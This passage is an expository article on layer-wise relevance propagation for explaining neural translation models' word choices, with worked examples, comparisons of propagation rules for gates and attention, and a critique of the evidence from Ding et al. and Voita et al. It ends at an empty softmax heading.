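# Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining the word choices of neural translation models

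## How a translation model picks a word, and what a relevance score is

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It takes the network's score for that output and divides it among the inputs, working backwards one layer at a time. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, where the inputs are pixels and the result is a heat map over the picture. Researchers later applied it to neural machine translation, where the inputs are words and the output to explain is the choice of one word in the translation.

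Older statistical systems built translations from phrase pairs and grammar rules, so a person could see which rule had produced which word. This is harder with a neural model, which keeps its intermediate results as long vectors of real numbers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017) gave this difficulty as their reason for bringing LRP to translation.

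### From the source sentence to the next word

The source sentence is the text to translate. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the architecture that much later work on translation builds on. The paper's English-German model had a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens, and each embedding in the base version was 512 numbers long.

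The model has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the source embeddings into new vectors, one per source token, that each also carry information about the rest of the sentence. The decoder produces the translation from these vectors, one token at a time. The output tokens produced so far are called the target prefix, and choosing the next token is called a decoding step.

Information moves between positions through attention. An attention layer computes a query vector for the position it is updating, and a key vector and a value vector for every position it can draw on. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key, measures how well the two match. The layer converts these matches into positive weights that sum to 1 and outputs the weighted average of the values. An encoder layer does this among the source tokens. A decoder layer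 does it twice, once over the target prefix, with a mask that blocks all later positions, and once over the encoder's vectors, which is how the source sentence enters the decoder. Each layer then runs every position through a small feed-forward network containing a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Recurrent models, which came earlier, instead update a hidden state word by word, but they also combine source and prefix at every step.

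At the top of the decoder a linear layer computes one number for each item in the vocabulary. This is the item's logit, an unnormalised score. The softmax function turns the logits s into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(s(k)) / Σ exp(s(m)), with the sum running over every item m in the vocabulary.

With a vocabulary of three items and logits of 3, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. In the simplest procedure, the model adds the most probable item to the prefix as the next token and begins the next decoding step. At each step, the model computes the probability of the next token given the source sentence and the target prefix. The product of these probabilities over all steps is the probability of the whole translation.

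Ding and colleagues use a three-word output to illustrate the question of how much each source word and each earlier output word contributes to the model's choice of the next word. The Chinese source is "zai niuyue", the model has already produced "in New", and it now produces "York". Both "niuyue" (the Chinese name of the city) and "New" could account for that choice, and Ding and colleagues expect them to receive more relevance than the other words.

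### Dividing the score

In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) start LRP from the logit of the top-scoring item rather than its probability. This logit measures support for one candidate, but the choice of word depends on how the candidates' logits compare. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, so a source word that raised all the logits equally could receive relevance for the chosen word without affecting which word was chosen.

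The central requirement of the method is conservation. Write R for the relevance of a neuron and f for the score under explanation. Then the relevances in every layer, from the output down to the inputs, must add up to the same total:

f = Σ R (top layer) = … = Σ R (input layer).

Bach and colleagues ensure this with two local conditions. A neuron j distributes its relevance R(j) among the neurons that fed into it, in portions they call messages. The messages leaving j must sum to R(j), and the relevance of a lower neuron i must equal the sum of the messages it receives. If both conditions hold throughout the network, no relevance is lost between layers. A real model represents each token as several hundred numbers, each with its own relevance, and Voita and colleagues define the token's relevance as the sum of these relevances.

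Conservation does not determine the size of each portion. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints, which algorithms with different results can all satisfy. They also give an example of a division that conserves the score but makes little sense. In a linear classifier, the score is a sum of terms, and each input could be given a portion in proportion to the absolute size of its term. The portions would add up to the score, but they would all have the same sign as the prediction, even for inputs whose terms had the opposite sign.

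What they propose instead is to divide by signed contribution. During the forward pass neuron i sends the product of its value x(i) and a connection weight w(i,j) to neuron j. Call this product z(i,j), and call the sum of all such products arriving at j, plus j's bias term if it has one, z(j). The basic rule is

R(i ← j) = R(j) · z(i,j) / z(j).

An input that supplied half of the sum gets half of the relevance R(j). If an input's product has the opposite sign to the sum, its relevance has the opposite sign to R(j). So when R(j) is positive, negative relevance marks evidence against the output.

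The activation function, such as the ReLU, does not appear in the formula. It affects a neuron's value, and so how much relevance the neuron receives from the layer above, but once R(j) is known, its division among j's inputs depends only on the products. The formula works for any layer that adds up its inputs and then applies a function to the sum. The softmax inside attention does not have that form, so a Transformer needs additional rules for it.

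Two terms keep relevance from being exactly conserved. The first is the bias, which absorbs or adds some relevance because it is part of z(j) but belongs to no input. The second is epsilon, a small number with the same sign as z(j), which also absorbs some relevance. Bach and colleagues add it to the denominator because the ratio can grow without limit as z(j) approaches zero. The basic rule with this term is called the epsilon rule. They also offer the alpha-beta rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately.

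### A worked example

A network small enough to check by hand makes the rule concrete. Let a source word have the value a = 2 and an earlier output word the value b = 1. Each word is a single number here, there are no bias terms, and epsilon is zero. Two hidden neurons receive these values:

h1 = ReLU(a + b) = 3

h2 = ReLU(3b) = 3

The chosen word's logit is 2·h1 − h2 = 6 − 3 = 3.

The backward pass starts with a relevance of 3 at the logit. The products feeding into the logit are 6 from h1 and −3 from h2, which sum to 3, so h1 receives 3 · 6/3 = 6 and h2 receives 3 · (−3)/3 = −3. One layer down, two thirds of h1's sum came from a and one third from b, so h1's relevance of 6 splits into 4 for a and 2 for b. All of h2's sum came from b, so b also receives the full −3.

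| Quantity | Value in the forward pass | Relevance | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 3 | 3 | starting point |
| h1 | 3 | 6 | 3 · 6/3 |
| h2 | 3 | −3 | 3 · (−3)/3 |
| a (source word) | 2 | 4 | 6 · 2/3 |
| b (earlier output word) | 1 | −1 | 6 · 1/3 − 3 |

The inputs' relevances, 4 for the source word a and −1 for the earlier word b, sum to 3, as conservation requires. The relevance of a exceeds the total score by 1, which offsets the −1 for b. This makes percentages awkward, since a would get more than 100%. The −1 for b is the sum of 2 through h1, where b supported the choice, and −3 through h2, where b opposed it. A heat map shows only this sum, so a word with strong effects in both directions can look almost neutral.

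At these input values neither ReLU changes its input, so the network computes 2(a + b) − 3b, which simplifies to 2a − b, and 4 and −1 are the values of those two terms. More generally, on ReLU networks without bias terms, the epsilon rule reduces to multiplying each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, collects this and several similar equivalences. The shortcut fails for real translation models because they have bias terms and attention weights that depend on the words.

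Dividing relevance by absolute size, as in the linear classifier above, gives very different scores for the same forward pass. The logit's 3 splits into 2 for h1 and 1 for h2, and the inputs end up with 4/3 for a and 5/3 for b, which also sum to 3. The earlier output word now gets more relevance than the source word, whereas under the basic rule it counts against the choice.

Epsilon's effect is easy to see when epsilon is large. With epsilon = 1 at the output, the denominator rises from 3 to 4, so h1 receives 4.5 and h2 receives −2.25. Only 2.25 of the original relevance of 3 is left to pass down.

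### Contribution and influence

So far, "contribution" has meant a portion of a number. But people who ask why a model wrote "York" usually want to know whether it would still have written "York" if the source had named another city, which is a question about causes. A word's causal influence on a decision is the change in the output when someone intervenes on the word, setting it to another value and letting the rest of the computation run. The same definition applies to components inside the model, such as a hidden neuron.

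Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) show in *Neural Network Attributions* that a neural network fits this framework with little adjustment. Each neuron is a variable that depends on the layer below, and an intervention overwrites one of those variables. For a particular input, the effect of setting neuron i to a value α is the output after the change minus the output before it. When the intervention deletes or replaces a token or component, the resulting change in output is the removal effect of that token or component. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prefer to average the effect over many settings of the other inputs, because interactions between inputs can hide a neuron's importance in any single case. For a translation decision, though, the single case matters, because the question is about one particular sentence and prefix.

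Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that causal effects need not add up to the score. Suppose the output is x1 · x2 and both inputs equal 1. Setting either input to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each has a removal effect of 1. The two effects total 2, whereas relevance scores that conserve the output must total 1.

Sarpong and Commey use the same product to show how much relevance scores depend on the reference input. Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one, assigns one half to each input when the reference is (0, 0). When the reference is (1, 0), it assigns nothing to x1 and everything to x2. Each result is correct for its reference. A Transformer contains many such products, because attention multiplies weights by values and both depend on the words.

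Sarpong and Commey class most attribution methods as associational, meaning that they describe how inputs and outputs go together and can be read as causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. The label seems to me too vague to establish much about LRP.

The backward pass uses the model's own weights and activations, through which one neuron affects another, rather than correlations across a data set. But it never intervenes by running the network in an altered state. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that evidence from observing a model does not justify claims about what an intervention would do, and that evidence from interventions over a set of inputs does not by itself justify claims about a single case.

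The translation literature does not always distinguish relevance from causal influence. Voita and colleagues write that LRP measures "the proportion of each token's influence". Conservation guarantees that the scores are proportions, but the claim that they are proportions of causal influence needs separate evidence.

To judge such claims, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. To show how much the two can differ, they imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with its help because the sensible-looking heat maps would coincide with correct answers, but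 the highlighting would not reflect the model's computation.

Expecting "niuyue" and "New" to matter most for "York" is a judgement of plausibility, and a heat map can match that expectation without being faithful to the model. The model might produce "York" after "New" regardless of the source sentence, and a faithful explanation would then give "niuyue" little relevance. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. They treat a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input matter, which an experimenter can test by erasing those parts.

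*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns this idea into a numerical condition, which it calls agreement. One predicts, using only the relevance scores, how much the logit will change under an intervention, such as replacing a token with a mask, then carries out the intervention and measures the actual change. The scores pass if the predicted and actual changes differ by no more than a tolerance fixed in advance. In the small network, a's relevance of 4 would mean predicting that the logit falls by 4 when a drops to zero.

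The same definition also requires the intervention to be of a kind that the model's training supports. Ordinary translation models are usually not trained on sentences with a word blanked out, so a large change in the output after a deletion may partly reflect how unusual the input is. This makes a failed prediction harder to interpret. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass every test, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

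## Relevance in a recurrent translation model: the first study, 2017

In 2017, researchers usually looked inside translation models by plotting their attention weights. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, reproduces one such plot, a grid whose grey levels show the attention weight between each English source word and each word of the French translation. Ding and colleagues objected that such a grid connects only source words with output words, leaves out the target prefix, and shows one layer in the middle of the network. They adapted LRP to translation because it can trace any neuron's value back to both source and target words.

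### The model and the backward pass

Their model was the recurrent encoder-decoder with attention that Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues had published in 2015. Its encoder reads the source sentence in both directions. One recurrent network runs from left to right, so its hidden state at the third word depends on the first three words. Another runs from right to left. The two states at position i, joined end to end, form the vector h(i). At decoding step j the model computes an attention weight α(j,i) for every source position and averages the vectors into a source context vector:

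c(j) = Σ α(j,i) · h(i), with the sum running over every source position i.

The decoder computes its new hidden state s(j) from c(j), its previous hidden state and the embedding of the previous output word. The final layers compute the word probabilities from s(j), c(j) and the previous word.

Relevance has to pass back through three kinds of operation. For each one Ding and colleagues define a weight ratio, the fraction of a neuron's relevance that goes to one of its inputs:

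- For a matrix multiplication, input u of neuron v gets W(u,v)·u / Σ W(u′,v)·u′, which is the basic rule.
- For an element-wise multiplication v = u1 · u2, the first factor gets u1 / (u1 + u2) and the second gets u2 / (u1 + u2).
- For a maximum, the largest input gets everything.

These formulas contain neither a bias term nor epsilon, so relevance is conserved exactly, but nothing keeps the ratios from becoming very large.

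The algorithm first makes a forward pass to compute the weight ratio of every connection. A backward pass then starts at the hidden state under study and works down to the embeddings. For each neuron, it multiplies the relevance of every neuron that this neuron feeds by the weight ratio of their connection, then adds the products to get the neuron's own relevance. The running time grows with the number of neurons in the network multiplied by the number of hidden states to explain and by the largest number of outgoing connections from any neuron. Attention weights take much less extra computation because the model computes them anyway. Ding and colleagues suggest speeding up the algorithm by computing in parallel on graphics processors and caching relevance values.

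They trained the model on 1.25 million Chinese-English sentence pairs, with 27.93 million Chinese and 34.51 million English words. It scored 32.73 BLEU on the NIST 2003 dataset, the development set used to choose the model. BLEU measures, from 0 to 100, how much a translation's word sequences overlap with those of human translations. Their examples come from the test set, NIST 2004. The same group built the method into a translation toolkit, described in *THUMT* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2017). A user clicks on a node in a drawing of the network to see the relevance of each source and target word for that node.

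### What the scores add up to

Ding and colleagues start the backward pass at internal vectors, rather than at the logit of the chosen word as in the small network of the first section. They explain the encoder's hidden states, the source context vector, the decoder's hidden state and the embedding of the target word. Every neuron in the vector starts with its own value as its relevance, so if that value is 0.3, the portions that reach the source words and the target prefix add up to 0.3. The relevance of one word for the whole vector is the sum of its portions over all neurons in the vector and all numbers in the word's embedding. With the sizes Zhang and colleagues used, 1,000 numbers per hidden layer and 620 per embedding, each cell of a heat map is a sum of 620,000 terms.

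The relevances of all the words therefore add up to the sum of the vector's coordinates. That sum is hard to interpret because a later layer multiplies each coordinate by its own positive or negative weight, so a large positive coordinate can lower the score of the word the model chooses.

In the small network, the starting point changes which word looks more relevant. Both hidden neurons have the value 3, and the logit is 2·h1 − h2. Starting from the logit, the source word a scored 4 and the earlier output word b scored −1. Starting from the hidden values, a scores 2 (its part of h1) and b scores 4 (1 from h1 and 3 from h2), so b looks twice as relevant as a. The hidden-layer scores also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. If h2 receives 6b instead of 3b and its outgoing weight changes from −1 to −0.5, the network computes the same logit for every input, but b's score rises from 4 to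 7.

Recurrent networks allow a similar change. In a network of tanh units, flipping the sign of a hidden unit along with its incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the outputs, but it does change the sum of the hidden state's coordinates. (The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.) Dividing a single coordinate among the words still has a clear meaning, but adding the coordinates up treats a positive value as if it meant the same thing in each. The sum may still be a usable rough indicator in practice, but Ding and colleagues don't test this.

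The target word's embedding raises a further difficulty because the model looks it up after choosing the word, so its coordinates are not sums of anything in the context. Ding and colleagues do not explain how they pass relevance from this vector back through the choice of word. They describe the result in one example in terms of the softmax layer, so the scores presumably reflect something close to the output, but they still differ from the relevance of the chosen word's logit.

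### Reading single translations

In the encoder, relevance is distributed much as one would expect. For "nian" (years) in a phrase meaning "in the last two years", the word just before it contributes more to the left-to-right hidden state than the word two places before. In the right-to-left hidden state, relevance generally falls with distance. For function words and punctuation, most of the relevance belongs to the word or mark itself.

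Relevance and attention can differ in the decoder. In the first decoder example, the model correctly translates the Chinese "wo canbai shi weile qiqiu" as "my visit is to pray". When it produces "visit", the attention weight is correctly highest on "canbai" (visit). The relevance for the context vector c(2) mostly matches the attention weights, but "shi" (is) also has some relevance. For the decoder's hidden state s(2), most source and target words have high relevance, and Ding and colleagues report that this also happened for most target words in other sentences. For the embedding of "visit", relevance is again concentrated on "canbai", and the earlier output word "my" also ranks high.

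Attention and relevance agree partly because of the arithmetic. If the attention weights are treated as ordinary weights, the relevance that c(j) passes to position i is α(j,i) times the sum of the coordinates of h(i), so a position with a high attention weight tends to have high relevance. The new information comes from the next stage, where relevance passes from h(2) to the words. The vector at "canbai" also contains information about its neighbours, which may be why "shi" receives relevance. An attention weight applies to a position in the encoder's output, but a reader can easily mistake it for a weight on the word at that position.

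The high values at s(2) are harder to interpret because the scores are not normalised. Unlike attention weights, the relevances for a hidden state add up to the sum of its coordinates, which varies between states, so high values in different rows of a heat map may not be comparable.

Ding and colleagues then turn to translation errors, with one example of each type.

In one example, the source says that President Musharraf won votes of confidence in the Senate and the House, but the translation ends after "in the senate" and omits "zhong" (House). When the model ended the sentence, attention was highest on "zhong", the correct word to translate next. For the context vector, the source's end-of-sentence marker was most relevant. For the output embedding, the most relevant words were that marker and "senate", which the model had just written. Ding and colleagues conclude that attention alone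 is not enough to analyse such an error, and that ending a sentence too early can cause omissions. However, the heat map covers only the end marker that the model produced. Finding out why the model did not choose "House" would require comparing its logit with the end marker's, or changing "senate" in the prefix to see whether the model continues.

The same translation contains the word "democratic", which has no counterpart in the source. For this word, the highest attention weight is on "xinren" (confidence), while relevance is greater for the source's end marker and some of the target words.

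In one example of repetition, the model translated a sentence meaning "In history, the people of America have the tradition of honesty" as "in the history of the history of the history of the americans". For the second "history", the most relevant words are "meiguoren" (Americans), "lishi" (history) and the English "the" immediately before it. Ding and colleagues infer that target-side context contributes significantly to repetition, along with wrong attention. The evidence is weak, because "the" also precedes the first, correct "history" and would presumably be relevant to almost any noun that follows it. They do not compare the two occurrences. The earlier "history" is also not among the most relevant words they list, though one might expect it to be if its presence had caused the repetition.

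The model translated a sentence about transatlantic relations as "a key topic of the meeting is to forge ahead", where "forge" is unrelated to the source. When the model wrote "forge", the attention weights favoured "kuadaxiyang" (transatlantic), but the relevance was spread over several source and target words. Ding and colleagues write that unrelated words are more likely when many context words have high relevance, but they give no counts. Establishing this would require comparing the spread at correct and incorrect words over many sentences. They also found a broad spread in the decoder's hidden state for most target words, so it cannot be a sign of error at every layer.

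In one example, the model lost a negation. The Chinese source says that without solving the problem of subsistence there will be no development to speak of. The model wrote "if we do not solve the problem of living, we will talk about development", which translates the first "bu" (not) but drops the second. Yet both attention and relevance rank the second "bu" as the most relevant source word for "about". Ding and colleagues suggest one possible reason for the omission, which is that the preceding words "will talk" may have had the most influence on the choice of "about".

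This case needs an intervention more clearly than any of the others. If deleting the second "bu" left the probability of "about" unchanged, the word's high relevance would be misleading. If the probability rose, the word had been lowering it, but not by enough to prevent the model from choosing "about". The published heat map is consistent with either result, because a score summed over the coordinates of a vector does not show whether a word supported or opposed the choice.

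None of the examples comes with an experiment of this kind. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* describes human evaluations of visualisation quality as exceptions at the time, so the 2017 paper was not unusual in relying on inspection. Its general finding that the target prefix matters is plausible and to be expected from the model's equations. This evidence does not establish how much the prefix matters or whether it explains these errors.

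### Splitting a product between a gate and a signal

Besides the choice of starting point, the element-wise product rule affects every one of these heat maps. The model's recurrent units are gated recurrent units (GRUs), and a gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies another number to control how much of it gets through. A GRU computes its new hidden state, in outline, as

new state = (1 − z) · old state + z · candidate,

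where the gate z depends on the current word and the old state. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) have more gates but use the same device. Relevance therefore meets several products at every position, and a rule has to divide it between the gate and the number that the gate controls, called the signal.

Ding and colleagues divide the relevance of a product between its two factors in proportion to their values. This resembles the basic rule, but that rule divides the relevance of a sum among its terms, and a product has no terms. The results can be strange. With a gate of 0.5 and a signal of −0.4, the product is −0.2 and the two values sum to 0.1, so the ratios are 0.5/0.1 = 5 and −0.4/0.1 = −4. A relevance of −0.2 then becomes −1 for the gate and +0.8 for the signal. If the signal is −0.5, the denominator is zero and the ratios are undefined.

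Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) proposed a different rule in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*. They give all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They reason that the gate does not need to be counted in the backward pass because it already determines the size of the product in the forward pass, and therefore how much relevance the product receives from the layer above.

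Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, add a mathematical argument. They approximate the relevance of the product as sigm(zg) · tanh(zs) · c, where zg and zs are the inputs to the gate and the signal, sigm is the function that keeps the gate between 0 and 1, and c is a constant. They then expand this expression around the nearest point where it is zero. Because the gate's factor is never zero, that point has zs = 0 and the same zg. The gate's first-order term therefore vanishes, and only the signal receives relevance. For large signals the tanh flattens out, and the first-order term no longer equals the relevance to be divided. If the tanh is replaced with a ReLU or no activation function, the two are equal. The argument depends on the reference point. If the reference were a state with the same signal and a nearly closed gate, the change would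 be attributed to the gate.

The rule can also reduce the relevance of early words in long sentences. Arras and colleagues show that, in a simplified LSTM, the relevance of an early input is multiplied by the forget gate's value at every later step. If that value were always 0.9, about 12% of the relevance would remain after 20 steps. The model's memory of that input shrinks by the same factor in the forward pass, so the fading relevance reflects how the network actually behaves.

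### Tests of the gate rules

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, compared the two rules and two other variants. They noted that Ding and colleagues had validated their method "only visually".

In their first test, the network had to output the sum of two implicitly marked numbers in a sequence. They trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single memory cell, and explained their outputs on 2,500 test sequences of 13 or 14 numbers. A good explanation should assign the two marked numbers relevance that rises and falls with their values, and the other numbers almost none.

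The second test used an LSTM that sorts film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Arras and colleagues took 1,849 sentences of at least ten words and removed up to three words from each. In sentences the classifier had labelled correctly, they removed the most relevant words first and measured how far its accuracy fell. They scaled the results so that removing random words scores 0, and removing words in order of how much the class probability changes when each is removed alone scores 100.

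| Rule for a product | Correlation with the first marked number | Relevance on the two marked numbers | Word-removal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | 1.00 | 99.95% | 97 |
| In proportion to the values (Ding and colleagues) | 0.01 | 18% | 15 |
| In proportion to the absolute values | 0.07 | 18% | −1 |
| Half each | 0.29 | 54% | −3 |

Two positions out of 13 or 14 make up about 15% of a sequence, so the proportional rule's 18% is close to the result of spreading relevance evenly over the input. In the review test, the rule also needed a stabiliser of 0.2 to avoid numerical problems, compared with 0.001 for the other rules.

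In a harder version of the arithmetic test, the network had to subtract the second marked number from the first, so it had to keep track of their order. The signal rule still gave the expected strong correlations, 0.985 and −0.993. Setting each number to zero and measuring the change did worse, with only 25% of the total effect falling on the two marked numbers. Arras and colleagues suspect that this happened because the network had never been trained on sequences with a marked number missing. If so, this is an example of unnatural inputs distorting the measured effect of removal.

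The arithmetic test somewhat favours the signal rule because it has no explicit markers, which are the sort of input that would work through a gate. Arras and colleagues left markers out on purpose, since it is unclear how much relevance a marker should get. The word-removal test does not have this bias, and the difference there is just as large. In earlier tests on the same classifier, Arras and colleagues deleted up to five words and also found the signal rule better than squared gradients and random deletion.

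All of this evidence comes from LSTMs that classify text or add numbers, with no target prefix and no attention over a source sentence. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) provide some evidence for GRUs in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. They treated gates as fixed weights, which amounts to the signal rule. In one test, a network predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and an explanation counted as correct if the most relevant word was the verb's subject. Across this test and a document-classification test, they found LRP to be one of the two most consistent methods. They did not test the proportional rule, so the direct comparison between the two rules still comes from LSTMs.

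Using the signal rule and starting from a class score also makes negation easier to study. Arras and colleagues averaged the relevance over 213 two-word phrases, such as "not good", that their review classifier had rated negative. The negation word averaged 2.5, supporting the negative rating, and the positive word averaged −1.4, opposing it. They had kept only negation words that the classifier usually recognised, so the averages describe successful cases. A similar average over translations with dropped negations would have been much more informative about "bu" than one heat map.

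The signal rule can be wrong for some inputs even when its average results are good, as adding a gate to the small network shows. Suppose h1 passes through a gate that is half open when b is 1 and closed when b is 0, and that its outgoing weight is 4 instead of 2. The logit is still 4 · 0.5 · 3 − 3 = 3, and the signal rule still gives 4 to a and −1 to b. Setting a to zero lowers the logit by 4, which matches its relevance. Setting b to zero closes the gate and sets h2 to zero, so the logit falls from 3 to 0. The signal rule therefore counts b, the earlier output word, as evidence against the choice, although removing it lowers the logit by 3. The proportional rule sends some relevance through the gate to b, but b's relevance is still negative, at about −0.4.

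Attention raises the same problem because an attention weight controls how much of a vector passes through. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) applies the signal rule to attention, treating the attention weight as the gate.

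## Passing relevance back through a Transformer translation model

Ding and colleagues used no separate rule for the softmax that produces attention weights. Their recurrent model had only one attention layer, while the base Transformer has 18. The Transformer also has 30 layer normalisations, which rescale each token's vector and, like the softmax, don't fit the basic rule.

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), by Voita, Sennrich, Titov and two co-authors, used the 2017 rules unchanged to rank the encoder's attention heads, which are parallel attention computations within one layer. The backward pass therefore stopped at the encoder layer under study and did not reach the words. In their later paper, Voita and colleagues wanted to compare the source sentence with the target prefix, so they had to trace relevance back to both sets of embeddings. They replaced the basic rule with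 the alpha-beta rule and added a second rule for operations that are not simple sums.

### The route of the backward pass

The model is a base Transformer that translates English into French, with six encoder layers and six decoder layers. A residual connection adds the input of each attention or feed-forward block to its output, and layer normalisation then rescales the sum. This is the original order, as *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) notes, but some later models normalise before each block. The order matters because the backward pass goes through the operations in reverse.

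For one decoding step, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the model forward on the source sentence and the target prefix, and keep every intermediate value.
2. Give the highest logit a relevance of 1 and every other logit a relevance of 0. Divide the 1 among the 512 coordinates of the top decoder vector at the current position, using the weights of the output projection.
3. In the top decoder layer, pass the relevance back through the last layer normalisation. At the residual sum, split it between the feed-forward network and the connection that bypasses the network. Take the network's part back through its two linear layers, then add the two parts together.
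4. Treat the attention to the source in the same way. Some of its relevance lands on the encoder's output vectors. Store that part separately for each source position.
5. Treat the attention to the prefix in the same way. This step moves some relevance to earlier output positions.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 in the five lower decoder layers, at every position that now holds relevance, and keep adding to the store.
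7. Pass the stored relevance down through the six encoder layers, each of which has one attention block and one feed-forward block.
8. For each source and prefix token, add up the relevances of its 512 input coordinates.

Starting from 1 instead of the logit's actual value changes only the scale of the relevance scores, because every rule divides relevance in proportion. When the prefix comes from a human translation, the model's top-scoring item may differ from the next word of that translation.

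Voita and colleagues describe step 4 as a leak of relevance from the decoder to the encoder. Relevance within the decoder shrinks from layer to layer, so conservation applies to the decoder and the store together. Tourni and Wijaya (2023), in *An Empirical study of Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, reused the method for models trained without parallel text. They likewise assume that relevance is conserved across tokens but not for each layer.

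The encoder needs only one backward pass, even though relevance enters it from six decoder layers. The fraction of relevance that each connection passes back depends only on the forward pass, so adding the relevance from all six layers and propagating the sum gives the same result as propagating each layer's relevance separately.

Step 6 also means that an earlier output position can matter a great deal to the decision while its word gets little relevance. In the "York" example, relevance may pass through attention to the prefix and reach the decoder's vector at the position of "New". That vector already contains information from the source sentence, added in the layers below, so some of its relevance can pass on to "niuyue". The score for the output word "New" includes only the relevance that reaches its embedding.

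### The alpha-beta rule

Under the basic rule, relevance can become very large when positive and negative products nearly cancel. The alpha-beta rule of Bach and colleagues prevents this without a stabiliser by separating the positive products from the negative ones and dividing each group by its own total.

Write z⁺(i,j) for the product z(i,j) if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and z⁻(i,j) for the product if it is negative and 0 otherwise. Let z⁺(j) be the sum of all the positive products arriving at neuron j, plus the neuron's bias if that is positive. Define z⁻(j) in the same way for negative values. The rule is

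R(i ← j) = R(j) · [α · z⁺(i,j) / z⁺(j) + β · z⁻(i,j) / z⁻(j)], with α + β = 1.

Neither ratio can be negative, because a negative number divided by a negative number is positive, and neither can exceed 1. Voita and colleagues set alpha to 1 and beta to 0, which leaves

R(i ← j) = R(j) · z⁺(i,j) / z⁺(j).

In the small network, the products arriving at the logit are 6 from h1 and −3 from h2. Only the 6 counts, so h1 receives the whole relevance of 3 and h2 receives nothing. One layer down, h1 has inputs of 2 from a and 1 from b, so a gets 2 and b gets 1.

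| | Basic rule | Alpha-beta rule (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 6 | 3 |
| h2 | −3 | 0 |
| a (source word) | 4 | 2 |
| b (earlier output word) | −1 | 1 |

Both columns conserve the logit of 3. The alpha-beta rule gives shares that are easy to read, with two thirds for the source word and one third for the earlier output word. But b now appears to support the choice, even though setting b to zero would raise the logit from 3 to 4. The rule has discarded the path through h2, where b had most of its effect. A positive score under this rule means that the word had some supporting path to the output, but does not show whether its overall effect supported the choice.

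Voita and colleagues also tried setting alpha and beta to one half each, but when they inspected the heat maps, they did not see "reasonable contribution patterns". In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this is a judgement of plausibility. Voita and colleagues report no test of the two settings against the model's behaviour.

The rejected setting of one half each also counts opposition as support. In the small network, h1 and h2 would both receive 1.5, even though one raised the logit and the other lowered it. Later papers use a different convention. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016), for instance, requires α − β = 1 and subtracts the negative part, so that opposing inputs receive negative relevance. The setting (1, 0) means the same in both conventions, but (½, ½) is possible only in the older one. The poor heat maps are therefore evidence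 against counting opposition as support, but hardly evidence about rules that give opposing inputs negative relevance.

Results from image classification suggest that choosing the setting by eye is risky. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, replaced pixels with random values, starting with the most relevant, and measured how quickly the classifier's score fell. They compared five settings on 5,000 images from each of two data sets: the epsilon rule with epsilon at 0.01, 1 and 100, and the alpha-beta rule with and without negative contributions. When they handled normalisation layers with the Taylor rule described next, the epsilon rule with epsilon at 1 came first on both data sets and the positive-only alpha-beta rule came last. Translation models may well behave differently, but Voita and colleagues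 combined the positive-only rule with the Taylor rule, the pairing that did worst in that comparison, based on how the heat maps looked.

### A rule for operations that are not sums

The alpha-beta rule requires a neuron's value to be a sum of products. A softmax output can't be written as such a sum, because every input affects it through the same fraction. Binder and colleagues had solved this problem for a normalisation layer in image classifiers by using a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curved function by a straight line.

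Let a neuron compute f(x) from n inputs, and choose a reference point r. Write f′(i) for the slope of f with respect to input i, measured at the actual input x. Moving from x to r along the straight line gives

f(r) ≈ f(x) + Σ f′(i) · (r(i) − x(i)).

Rearranging for f(x) gives

f(x) ≈ f(r) + Σ f′(i) · (x(i) − r(i)).

Each term of the sum belongs to one input. The value at the reference point, f(r), is the zero-order term and belongs to none of them, so Binder and colleagues divide it equally. The contribution of input i is then

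z(i,j) = f(r)/n + f′(i) · (x(i) − r(i)).

These contributions replace the products in the alpha-beta rule. For their own layer, Binder and colleagues used a reference point that kept the neuron being normalised and set its neighbours to zero. Voita and colleagues use the zero vector throughout, which turns the second term into slope times input. They apply the formula to the softmax in attention layers, to layer normalisation and to residual connections.

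#### Softmax

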